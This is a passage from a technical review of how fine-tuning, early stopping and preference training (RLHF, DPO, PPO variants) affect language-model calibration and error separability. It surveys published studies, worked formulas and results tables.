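Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested how calibration changes with the share of fine-tuning examples that contain facts the model already learned in pretraining. They made six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with the share of these known examples rising from none to all, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. ECE rose with the share of known examples, both on OpenBookQA and on two other tests. The pattern also appeared in three other models and on open-ended medical questions.

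The training curves suggest why. For the model trained on known examples, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. For the model trained on unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the model trained on known examples had an average confidence above 85% on both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.85 for the model trained on unknown examples, so the choice of training data affected separability as well as calibration. But these AUROCs compare the two datasets at a single point in training, so they don't show whether either model's AUROC fell over time.

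An earlier study gives a reason for caution about training on new facts, even though the evidence above might seem to favour it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right.

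The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. By epoch 50, when the model had fitted everything, they had become harmful. The effect was clearest when the training set contained only unknown facts:

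| Training set | Test questions | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy at epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unknown facts | All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Only unknown facts | Those the model reliably knew before | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Only reliably known facts | All | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Only reliably known facts | Those the model reliably knew before | 98.7% | 98.4% |

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew reached 93% in the first one or two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained only on known facts. The cause seems to be interference between similar names. Learning that an invented city called "Bergadena"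 is in Greece led the model to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random identifiers did almost no harm, even with a million of them.

These findings don't directly conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, because Gekhman and Kaplan measured accuracy, not confidence. Confidence may have fallen along with accuracy, as it did in the overtrained OLMo models. But if average confidence stayed at 93% in Kaplan's experiment while accuracy fell to 78%, the ECE would be at least 0.15. The training tasks also differ. On a multiple-choice question, learning an "unknown" example means learning to prefer a different listed option, which may be easier than storing a new fact about an obscure town.

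Timing could also reconcile them. Unknown examples may limit the model's confidence while it is still struggling to learn them, but not once it has memorised them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) offers some support. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on materials science and varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training set. ECE was about the same for every share after one epoch, but rose with the share after three and five epochs. This is only a partial test, because a fact that appears once in a fine-tuning set isn't necessarily new to the model. A full test would track accuracy, ECE and AUROC through a long run on known facts and another on unknown facts, using the same model and the same kind of question.

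For now, developers have reason to avoid long fine-tuning runs on either kind of material. Discarding known examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, expected calibration error (ECE) fell on one set of science questions but rose on OpenBookQA.

### A procedure for choosing the epoch

The developer should save a checkpoint after every epoch and test each one, along with the original model, on the same held-out questions. Accuracy, loss on the reference answers, ECE and AUROC are worth plotting against epoch.

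The held-out set should include some questions that the original model answered reliably, because a fall in accuracy there is an early sign of the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. It should also include questions from other tasks the model will have to handle. *Continual Calibration* (2026) tested sets of candidate labels designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on a sentiment task, the sets contained the right label only 67% of the time on average, although mean accuracy stayed within five points of its starting level. On one language-inference test, the figure fell from 87% to 34%, while accuracy changed by two points.

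Choosing by a single curve can lead to very different epochs. In one of Ruan and colleagues' LoRA runs, validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2 and validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. They recommend training for one to four epochs, or taking the most accurate checkpoint whose perplexity stays within a chosen limit. Neither rule looks at the error signal itself, so the final choice should depend on how people will use the model:

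| Intended use | What to compare across epochs |
|---|---|
| Every answer goes out without review | Accuracy, including on less familiar questions |
| People review the least confident answers | Error rate among the answers they won't review |
| Users see a percentage next to each answer | ECE after recalibration, and AUROC |
| Software samples several answers and picks one | Accuracy of the picked answer, and AUROC of agreement |

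If two epochs differ by less than the null test described above, the earlier one is safer because the model has had less time to memorise. Early stopping doesn't fully prevent memorisation, though. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights on up to 5,000 examples. Word-for-word memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before perplexity or task performance was at its best. They suggest stopping when the model's continuations of training texts share, on average, 20% of their short word sequences with the originals. This may help with private data, but they didn't test whether it protects calibration.

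If the learning rate falls to zero over each run, a new three-epoch run will end with much smaller updates than the third epoch of a ten-epoch run, so the resulting model could behave differently. The developer should either deploy the saved checkpoint or repeat all the tests on the new run. In both cases, the final figures should come from questions the developer did not use to make the choice, because the best of ten noisy results will usually look better than it is.

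### An example from code generation

Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on programming examples and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. Their figures for every second epoch were:

| Epoch | Perplexity | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 37.80% | 62 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 46.95% | 77 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 48.17% | 79 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 50.61% | 83 |
| 8 | 3.26 | 48.17% | 79 |
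| 10 | 4.08 | 50.61% | 83 |

Choosing the model with the lowest perplexity would mean not fine-tuning at all, and that model solved 15 fewer problems than the one from epoch 2. Epochs 6 and 10 tied for the highest accuracy on this test, but the four extra epochs raised perplexity by more than half, so epoch 10 is hard to justify.

The choice between epochs 2 and 6 is closer. The model solved six more problems at epoch 6, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points. Calculating the paired standard error requires the result for each problem. The accuracy gain alone is therefore weak evidence for choosing epoch 6.

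Suppose the gain is real and the developer wants to withhold programs in which the model has low confidence. Ruan and colleagues don't report an AUROC for this task, but the AUGRC formula shows how large a loss of separability the extra accuracy could offset. If the AUROC at epoch 2 were 0.75, the AUGRC would be

$$0.25 \times 0.470 \times 0.530 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.530^2 \approx 0.203$$

Because accuracy is higher at epoch 6, an AUROC of about 0.68 there would match epoch 2 on the share of wrong programs accepted, averaged over all thresholds. Epoch 6 would be better on this measure only if its measured AUROC were above 0.68.

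The best number of epochs can depend just as much on the questions people will ask. In the maths run where perplexity and accuracy favoured different epochs, the checkpoint from epoch 1 averaged 51.3% on familiar tests and 71.3% on less familiar ones, while the checkpoint from epoch 9 averaged 53.0% and 67.9%. A developer who expects questions unlike the training problems would do better to stop after one epoch, although the average on familiar tests would be slightly less than two points lower.

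## Why stopping early can preserve the signal

In the fine-tuning runs above, confidence often kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. The same thing can happen in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which is simple enough for researchers to prove why. The method multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds of a yes, which the method converts into a probability:

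$$p(w;x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x\cdot w}}$$

If the label y is 1 for yes and −1 for no, the loss on one example is ln(1 + exp(−y x·w)), which is the logarithmic score again. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, which makes every prediction 50%, and lowers the average loss step by step.

### Why the weights keep growing

When there are at least as many features as training examples, some choice of weights nearly always fits every training label, including the incorrect ones. Multiplying those weights by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimize the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps making the weights larger, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1.

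The model's confidence grows more slowly as training continues, but it never stops growing. With one training example, one feature equal to 1 and a learning rate of 1, the model takes about 10 steps to reach 90% confidence, 80 to reach 98.8% and 1,000 to reach 99.9%.

With noisy labels, this confidence is unjustified. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, so the best possible prediction is right 90% of the time. The correct log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Doubling the weights doubles the log-odds to 4.4, a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%.

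| Weights | Log-odds | Confidence | Training loss if the model has fitted every label | Expected loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size | 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| Doubled | 4.4 | 98.8% | 0.012 | 0.452 |
| Tripled | 6.6 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.661 |

The training loss keeps falling, but the expected loss on new examples rises without limit because the model grows ever more confident in its predictions while one new label in ten contradicts them. Accuracy on new examples is 90% in every row. The ECE rises from zero to almost 0.10, which is the error rate.

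Growth in scale doesn't affect the ranking, and dividing all the log-odds by a temperature of 2 would completely undo the doubling.

A change in the direction of the weights is harder to repair than a change in their scale. To fit a mislabelled example, the model has to put weight on accidental features that distinguish it from similar examples, and new examples may share those features. Suppose a right answer has log-odds of 3 and a wrong one has log-odds of 1. If the accidental features lower the right answer's log-odds by 1.5 and raise the wrong answer's by 1.5, they become 1.5 and 2.5. The model is then more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one, and changing the temperature cannot reverse that order.

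### What early stopping guarantees

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent stopped at a good moment with gradient descent that runs forever. It assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that the labels follow a logistic model with some true weights w\*. Its main results concern problems where the labels contain a constant amount of noise and the features vary in at least as many independent directions as there are training examples. The model can then fit all the training labels, even though no weights could predict every new one.

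They measure calibration error by

$$\mathcal{C}(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,p(w;x) - \Pr(y=1 \mid x)\,\bigr|^2$$

This is a stricter standard than a low ECE because the probability has to be right for each input, not just on average over inputs with similar confidence. Model A, which gave every answer 70% confidence, would do badly on it if its chance of being right varied between questions.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for every problem that meets their assumptions, there is a stopping time at which the expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows. The calibration error is at most half the excess loss, so it approaches zero too. The error rate also approaches the best achievable rate, which statisticians call consistency. Ranking benefits as well, though Wu and colleagues don't discuss it, because a model whose probabilities are nearly right for every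 input will rank its answers about as well as the inputs allow.

If training never stops, the expected loss grows without limit and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Adding examples doesn't help if the model can still fit them all perfectly. Growth in scale alone can produce this result, so the result doesn't by itself show that the ranking gets worse.

The proof partly explains why timing matters. In the simpler case where the true weights have a finite length, training should stop when the training loss first drops to the level the true weights would achieve, which is about 0.325 in the example with 10% noise. Wu and colleagues show that, one step before that point, the model's weights are no farther from the true weights than they were at the start, so they are at most twice as long as the true weights. Weights of limited length can't fit much noise once there are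 enough examples, so the loss on new data stays close to the training loss. Pushing the training loss well below 0.325 would mean fitting wrong labels.

Early stopping therefore works much like a penalty on large weights. After t steps at learning rate η, the weights point within 45 degrees of those that a penalty of strength 1/(ηt) would produce. The ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, so the match is loose.

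Another of their theorems concerns the error rate, which depends only on the direction of the weights. It covers problems where only a few directions matter for the label and the number of features grows slightly faster than the number of examples n. Any linear model that fits every training label then has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by √(ln n). Going from a thousand examples to a trillion would only halve that bound. An early-stopped model needs far fewer examples for the same improvement, so in these problems fitting every label does damage that recalibration can't repair. The theorem doesn't cover AUROC, but a wrong direction can spoil the ranking too, as in the example above.

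Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. The expected loss and the error rate were close to their best values at a suitable stopping time, and both rose as the model approached a perfect fit.

### Flipped labels and pretrained models

In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) study early stopping without assuming that labels follow a logistic model, an assumption that is convenient but often false. In their model, each example comes from one of two Gaussian clouds, and its label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half. They stop training when the weights reach four times the length of w\*, which here is a particular set of weights that gives the best possible classifier. They prove that, for many kinds of data, the resulting error rate approaches the best possible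 one as fast as any method could guarantee in the worst case.

They also prove that models which fit every label can need exponentially more examples, without assuming, as Wu and colleagues do, that only a few directions matter. In one of their cases, the variance of the features falls with the square of their rank. Halving the early-stopped model's excess error then takes about 2.8 times as many examples. For models that fit every label, the lower bound on the excess error halves only when the number of examples grows from a thousand to a million and the number of features grows slightly faster than that. In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the error rate fell and then rose as training approached a perfect fit.

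The proof includes what Buna and colleagues call a calibration result, which converts a bound on the loss into a bound on the error rate. This is unrelated to the usual sense of calibration, in which 90% confidence means 90% accuracy. No logistic model can be fully calibrated in that sense on this data, because with 10% of labels flipped, the true probability of a label never exceeds 90%, while the model's confidence approaches 100% for points far from the boundary. Even with no flipped labels, their rule lets the weights grow to about twice the length that would give calibrated probabilities.

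A model with nearly the right direction ranks its answers nearly as well as possible, even if it is poorly calibrated and its stated probabilities are far too high. This is because the chance that a prediction is right rises steadily with the distance from the boundary between the two clouds. This conclusion follows from Buna and colleagues' model, though they don't draw it themselves.

In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) ask why two to five epochs are usually enough to fine-tune a pretrained language model. They consider a transformer so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights during fine-tuning. At the best stopping time, its squared error is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. They argue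 for stopping soon because the pretrained model is already fairly close to the target, and because errors from the small departures from linearity build up with every step.

This theory leaves out the mechanism that makes confidence grow. It covers regression with a squared loss, where the model tries to match a number and ever-larger weights would overshoot it. Sun and Raskutti run their experiments on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model, using tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They vary the task and the amount of training data, and measure squared error and accuracy. They offer a plausible account of why short fine-tuning gives accurate models, but no evidence about calibration or separability.

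### When accuracy rises and the ranking gets worse

Experiments on image classifiers directly show AUROC falling during training, which the theorems do not. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied Pythia, trained a ResNet110 network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the highest class probability as the network's confidence and used AUROC to measure how well it separated correct predictions from errors. Late in training, AUROC fell while test accuracy continued to rise. They call this "reliable overfitting" and report that it also occurs with other networks and datasets.

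The graph shows the decline but doesn't give the peak value, so its size is uncertain. The selection effect could also explain part of the decline, since the study didn't follow the same images across checkpoints.

Zhu and colleagues explain the decline using the shape of the loss around the final weights. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. A correct prediction becomes wrong when the probability of the right class falls below that of another class, and a wide gap between the two makes this harder. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect networks at flat minima to have higher confidence in their correct predictions, and a larger difference in confidence between correct and wrong ones.

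The argument explains high confidence in correct predictions better than it explains low confidence in errors, because a wrong prediction with a wide gap is just as stable as a correct one when the weights change. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, the longer journal version of the work, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also argue that models at flat minima tend to rely less on misleading features, so a misclassified image should end up closer to the boundary. This is plausible, but they don't measure it directly.

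Their results are stronger than the argument. They combined two methods for finding flat minima, one that averages the weights of several checkpoints and one that trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights shift slightly. Averages over three runs of ResNet110 were:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.30% | 0.901 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flat minima | 94.36% | 0.941 | 0.005 |
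| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 73.30% | 0.849 | 0.150 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flat minima | 75.60% | 0.874 | 0.023 |

The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because accuracy was almost the same. A network that is right 94% of the time can have a much better ranking than standard training gave it, so high accuracy alone doesn't explain the low AUROC. AUROC also kept improving until the end of the flat-minima runs, which suggests that long training doesn't have to damage the signal.

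The practical gain is smaller than one might expect from the AUROC. If a user sets the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions, 43.3% of the standard network's errors also get through, compared with 39.4% of the flat-minima network's. On 10,000 test images, that is about 247 accepted errors versus 222. The gains were also smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where AUROC rose from 0.865 to 0.869 for one network and from 0.862 to 0.877 for another.

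Temperature scaling couldn't recover the lost ranking. Even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature using the test images, the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.908 to 0.909.

Stopping early improved AUROC, but the early checkpoints were much less accurate. The standard CIFAR-10 network has an AUGRC of about 0.0069. Under the AUGRC formula, a hypothetical earlier checkpoint with 90% accuracy would need an AUROC of about 0.98 to match that. A better ranking is unlikely to make up for the extra errors while accuracy is still rising quickly.

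### How far this carries to language models

The problem starts when a model trains on labels it has already fitted, which doesn't happen in a single pass of pretraining on fresh text. In the example with 10% noise, only 90% of new labels match the prediction of a model that is 98.8% confident. The average gradient then lowers the model's log-odds in proportion to the gap of 0.088, and its confidence moves back towards 90%. When a model trains again on labels it has already fitted, each label pushes its own probability higher. Wu and colleagues note that one pass of gradient descent has guarantees similar to early stopping in linear regression, but they don't prove this for noisy logistic regression.

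Fine-tuning for many epochs is a closer match, since the model has far more weights than training examples and can fit nearly every example. In one run by Ruan and colleagues, ECE rose between epochs 3 and 10 while accuracy barely changed, which looks like growth in scale. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments look more like a change in direction. A fact that is new to the model resembles a noisy label, because nothing the model has already learned predicts the answer, and fitting many such facts made it forget others. Wang and colleagues' results fit less well, because training on facts the model had already learned gave a lower AUROC than training on new ones, which growth in scale alone can't explain.

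These are only analogies, because a transformer is not a linear model and most fine-tuning runs end after a few epochs with a learning rate near zero, long before the limit that the theorems describe. There is also little evidence so far of reliable overfitting in language models. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, ranking by average token probability mostly improved between the first and final epochs. But those runs stopped soon after validation results levelled off, whereas the image classifiers trained for 200 epochs, so the ranking could still get worse with longer training.

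A developer also can't use the stopping times from the theorems. Wu's and Buna's depend on the true weights or the best classifier, which nobody knows in practice. Sun and Raskutti say that theirs can't be computed either, and they recommend stopping when the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss may end training too soon for some purposes. Growth in the scale of the logits alone can raise that loss. If accuracy and AUROC were still improving slowly, a developer who stopped there would lose those gains to avoid a problem that temperature scaling could have fixed afterwards. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy instead risks a lower AUROC. When Zhu and colleagues averaged checkpoints, selecting them for accuracy gave slightly higher accuracy than averaging all the later ones (94.68% against 94.52%) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.931 against 0.937).

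A developer could separate the two kinds of damage by fitting a temperature at every checkpoint on one held-out set and comparing the rescaled losses on another. If the rise in loss disappears, the model had mainly become overconfident. If it remains, the model has changed in a way that a single temperature can't correct, and an earlier checkpoint may be the better choice.

The best stopping point for one dataset may also be too early for a larger one. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) found that in boosting, a method that improves a predictor by adding many small corrections, the best stopping point came later with more data and the range of acceptable stopping points widened.

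## Checking a model after training on human preferences

Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident by repeating the same replies until the model memorises them, but preference training can do so without repetition. It rewards replies that people like, and a reply gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 99%. For an idealised version of this training, we can calculate the effect on the model's probabilities.

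### How a reward changes a model's probabilities

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. For a prompt x, training looks for the distribution π over replies y that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define

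$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π and the divergence can't be negative, so the best π is π\*. Training that reaches the optimum therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

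The same formula applies to DPO. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a DPO model acts as its own reward model, with a reward of β ln(π/π_ref). Solving for π gives the same exponential factor.

For two possible answers A and B, training adds a fixed amount to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

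Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, the reward for A is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so after training the model gives A 92% and B 8%. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. If the reference model was calibrated and the reward carries no information about the truth, A is still right only 60% of the time, and the model is overconfident by 32 percentage points. If the reward had favoured B by 1, the model would have switched to B with 83% confidence and been right 40% of the time.

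A reward that tracks the truth can justify some of the extra confidence. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, where evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects its strength. If the reward model favours the true answer in a fraction q of cases, independently of the reference model's prediction, the correct factor is q/(1 − q). A factor of e² is right only if q is about 88%. If q is 73%, the model should be about 80% confident in A after the reward favours it, not 92%.

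The choice of β largely determines whether the factor is too big. When raters prefer one reply 73% of the time, or by odds of 2.7 to 1, a reward model learns a difference of 1 between the replies. At the optimum, the factor is those odds raised to the power 1/β. A β of 0.5 squares the odds, and a β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, which would take our 60% answer to 99.997%. Developers have reasons to choose a small β that are unrelated to how reliable the raters are, such as wanting a more helpful assistant.

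The effect on separability depends on how the reward varies between questions. If the reward difference is proportional to the reference model's log-odds, training multiplies all the log-odds by the same number. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature, so raising it again restores the original probabilities. But suppose a calibrated reference model is 80% confident on one question and 60% on another. If the reward difference is zero on the first and 1 on the second, perhaps because raters liked the style of one reply, the model ends up 80% confident on the first and 92% on the second. Its confidence now ranks the two questions in the wrong order, and no single temperature can correct that.

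### What more optimisation does

Training starts at the reference model and moves towards the optimum. Let u be the amount that training has added so far to the log-odds of A, and p the current probability of A. The gradient of the objective with respect to u is

$$\frac{dJ}{du} = p(1-p)\,\bigl(r_A - r_B - \beta u\bigr)$$

In the example, training raises u from 0 to 2. The model's confidence in A is 80% when u is 1 and 92% when u reaches 2, where the penalty cancels the reward and further steps change nothing. Without a penalty, the gradient stays positive and the confidence approaches 100%. So a longer run brings the model closer to a limit that the reward and β determine.

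Developers can move this limit without noticing. If they start a second round of preference training with the finished model as the new reference, the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards the original. Two rounds with the same reward multiply the odds by e⁴, which raises the 60% answer's probability to 98.8%. The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. A network shares its weights across all prompts, so its probabilities on exam questions could drift even if its replies to the training prompts stay close to the reference.

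### Early comparisons with pretrained models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two calibration plots for the same subset of MMLU questions, one for the pretrained model and one for the post-trained model. OpenAI grouped all four answer options of every question by the probability GPT-4 gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration much worse.

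A loss of accuracy probably explains little of the loss of calibration, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams. But the plots compare the model before and after all of its post-training, and OpenAI published almost no details of the method. The plots don't show which stage caused the loss of calibration, or whether the post-trained model still gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues later compared base models with instruction-tuned and DPO versions, and also found that post-training could undo good calibration.

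Kadavath and colleagues had already found a similar problem in 2022. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless were badly miscalibrated. A simple change, raising the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations. For a question with two options, that would lower a confidence of 92% to 72%.

The same temperature worked on all three evaluations. If RLHF had raised confidence by very different amounts on different kinds of question, a single temperature would not have worked for all of them. The result is consistent with the reward adding to the log-odds in proportion to their original size, here by about 1.5 times that size. However, this was only a quick experiment, and Kadavath and colleagues showed calibration curves for these models but no AUROC. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature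 can't correct.

### When instruction tuning does the damage

Zhu and colleagues, who followed Pythia through pretraining, tested fine-tuning and RLHF separately and came to a different conclusion. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, for three epochs on instructions paired with replies. The Alpaca dataset contained replies generated by an OpenAI model, and the OpenAssistant dataset contained conversations written by volunteers. They then measured ECE on the same three tasks they had used for Pythia.

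Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and in almost all their runs more epochs made it worse still. Training on Alpaca data harmed calibration more than training on the same amount of OpenAssistant data. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after the first epoch, then deteriorated quickly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's replies are too similar to one another, and the replies do form tighter clusters when mapped by meaning. With LoRA adapters, additional epochs often changed expected calibration error (ECE) by only about 0.001.

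They then applied RLHF to the model that had been trained on Alpaca for three epochs. Three epochs of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a model in small steps, caused no significant further rise in ECE.

This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. OpenAI compared its finished model with a pretrained one, so its plots include any loss of calibration from supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF on a model that fine-tuning had already made less calibrated. That model may also have had less room to become more confident. In the example with a reward difference of 1 and a β of 0.5, an answer starting at 60% gains 32 percentage points, while one starting at 95% gains about 4.

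Their RLHF was also mild, since they trained only LoRA adapters and used a learning rate about a twentieth of the one for LoRA instruction tuning. LoRA also limited the damage from instruction tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the adapters. The reward model may have mattered too. It was trained on GPT-4's rankings of whole replies to Alpaca instructions, and may have scored "A" and "B" about equally as answers to an exam question. In that case the formula predicts little change on MMLU.

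Zhu and colleagues showed that preference training does not always make calibration much worse, while Kadavath and colleagues showed that a model can be badly miscalibrated after RLHF. Neither result supports a general rule about RLHF. To find out which stage weakened a model's error signal, a developer has to test the model before fine-tuning, between fine-tuning and preference training, and after preference training.

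### Reward models that favour confident wording

The formula applies to every part of a reply, including any statement of confidence. If raters prefer replies that sound sure, or reward models give higher scores to them, training will make those replies more likely even if the answers stay the same.

Leng and colleagues looked for this preference in ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a DPO model used as a reward model. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of the replies. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

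When two copies of the same reply differed only in the confidence score, both reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher. They did so even for the worse replies, for which low confidence would have been more appropriate. When the better reply had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the models rated the worse reply higher much more often than they did when neither reply had a score.

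Leng and colleagues proposed two fixes. One, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on the same kind of pairs, so that it prefers high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence s from the reply, scores what is left as r̂, and compares that with a running average of recent scores r̄. The model then receives

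$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

with s rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a reply scores 0.5 above the average, stating 90% confidence earns an extra 0.4. If it scores 0.5 below, the same statement costs 0.4.

They ran each method on 20,480 prompts and tested the results on six datasets. For Llama 3 8B answering directly, without written reasoning, the averages of their results over the six datasets are:

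| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.426 | 0.551 | 51.5% |
| Standard PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 54.1% |
| PPO with requests for confidence, original reward model | 0.459 | 0.506 | 53.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 54.4% |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 53.6% |

Llama's ECE was lower after standard PPO than before on four of the six datasets, so these figures don't support Leng and colleagues' claim that standard PPO makes calibration worse for that model. Mistral 7B's ECE rose by only 0.002 to 0.014 in its direct answers to school maths, science and common-sense questions. A likely reason is that the prompts for standard PPO included no request for a confidence score, so the reward model's tendency to reward high scores had little chance to affect training.

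In the third row, the reward model stayed the same, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence. AUROC fell almost to chance. On school maths, ECE was 0.8954 and accuracy 0.1046, which add up to exactly 1, and AUROC was 0.5. A model with that accuracy would produce exactly this ECE and AUROC if it stated full confidence in every answer. The same happened on an object-counting task. This is strong evidence that a biased reward can remove nearly all the information from stated confidence.

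Both fixes reduced ECE, kept accuracy close to that of standard PPO, and preserved most of PPO's gain on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. But neither raised average AUROC much above its level before PPO, so stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. A deployer who looked only at ECE would overestimate the fixes.

The PPO-C formula also has a weakness that more training could expose. For any given reply, the reward changes linearly with the stated confidence s. The reward is therefore highest at 100% confidence if the reply is expected to score above average and at 0% if it is expected to score below, so the formula is not a proper scoring rule. It also uses the reward model's score in place of the truth, so a fluent wrong answer that scores above average still gets a higher reward if the model states higher confidence in it.

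### Whether the signal is lost or only badly expressed

In Leng and colleagues' third condition, the model's stated confidence became nearly useless for spotting its errors, but its answer probabilities may have remained useful. Other studies of finished chat models suggest that answer probabilities often remain useful after post-training, even when they are badly calibrated.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using two versions of the prompt for each set, and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident. Calibration error had no significant correlation with accuracy (−0.21), but AUROC was strongly correlated with it (0.83). AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which barely did better than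 guessing on many questions, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo.

However, models with similar accuracy could have different AUROCs. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both right about 67% of the time, but SOLAR had an AUROC of 0.599 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.757. Differences in post-training could explain this gap, but so could differences in pretraining or model size.

Plaut and colleagues also showed that a deployer can use these probabilities without calibrating them. They gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and minus one or minus two for a wrong answer. A calibrated model should answer when its confidence exceeds one half under the one-point penalty, or two thirds under the two-point penalty. An overconfident model needs a higher threshold. Twenty questions with known answers were enough to choose a threshold that substantially improved the scores.

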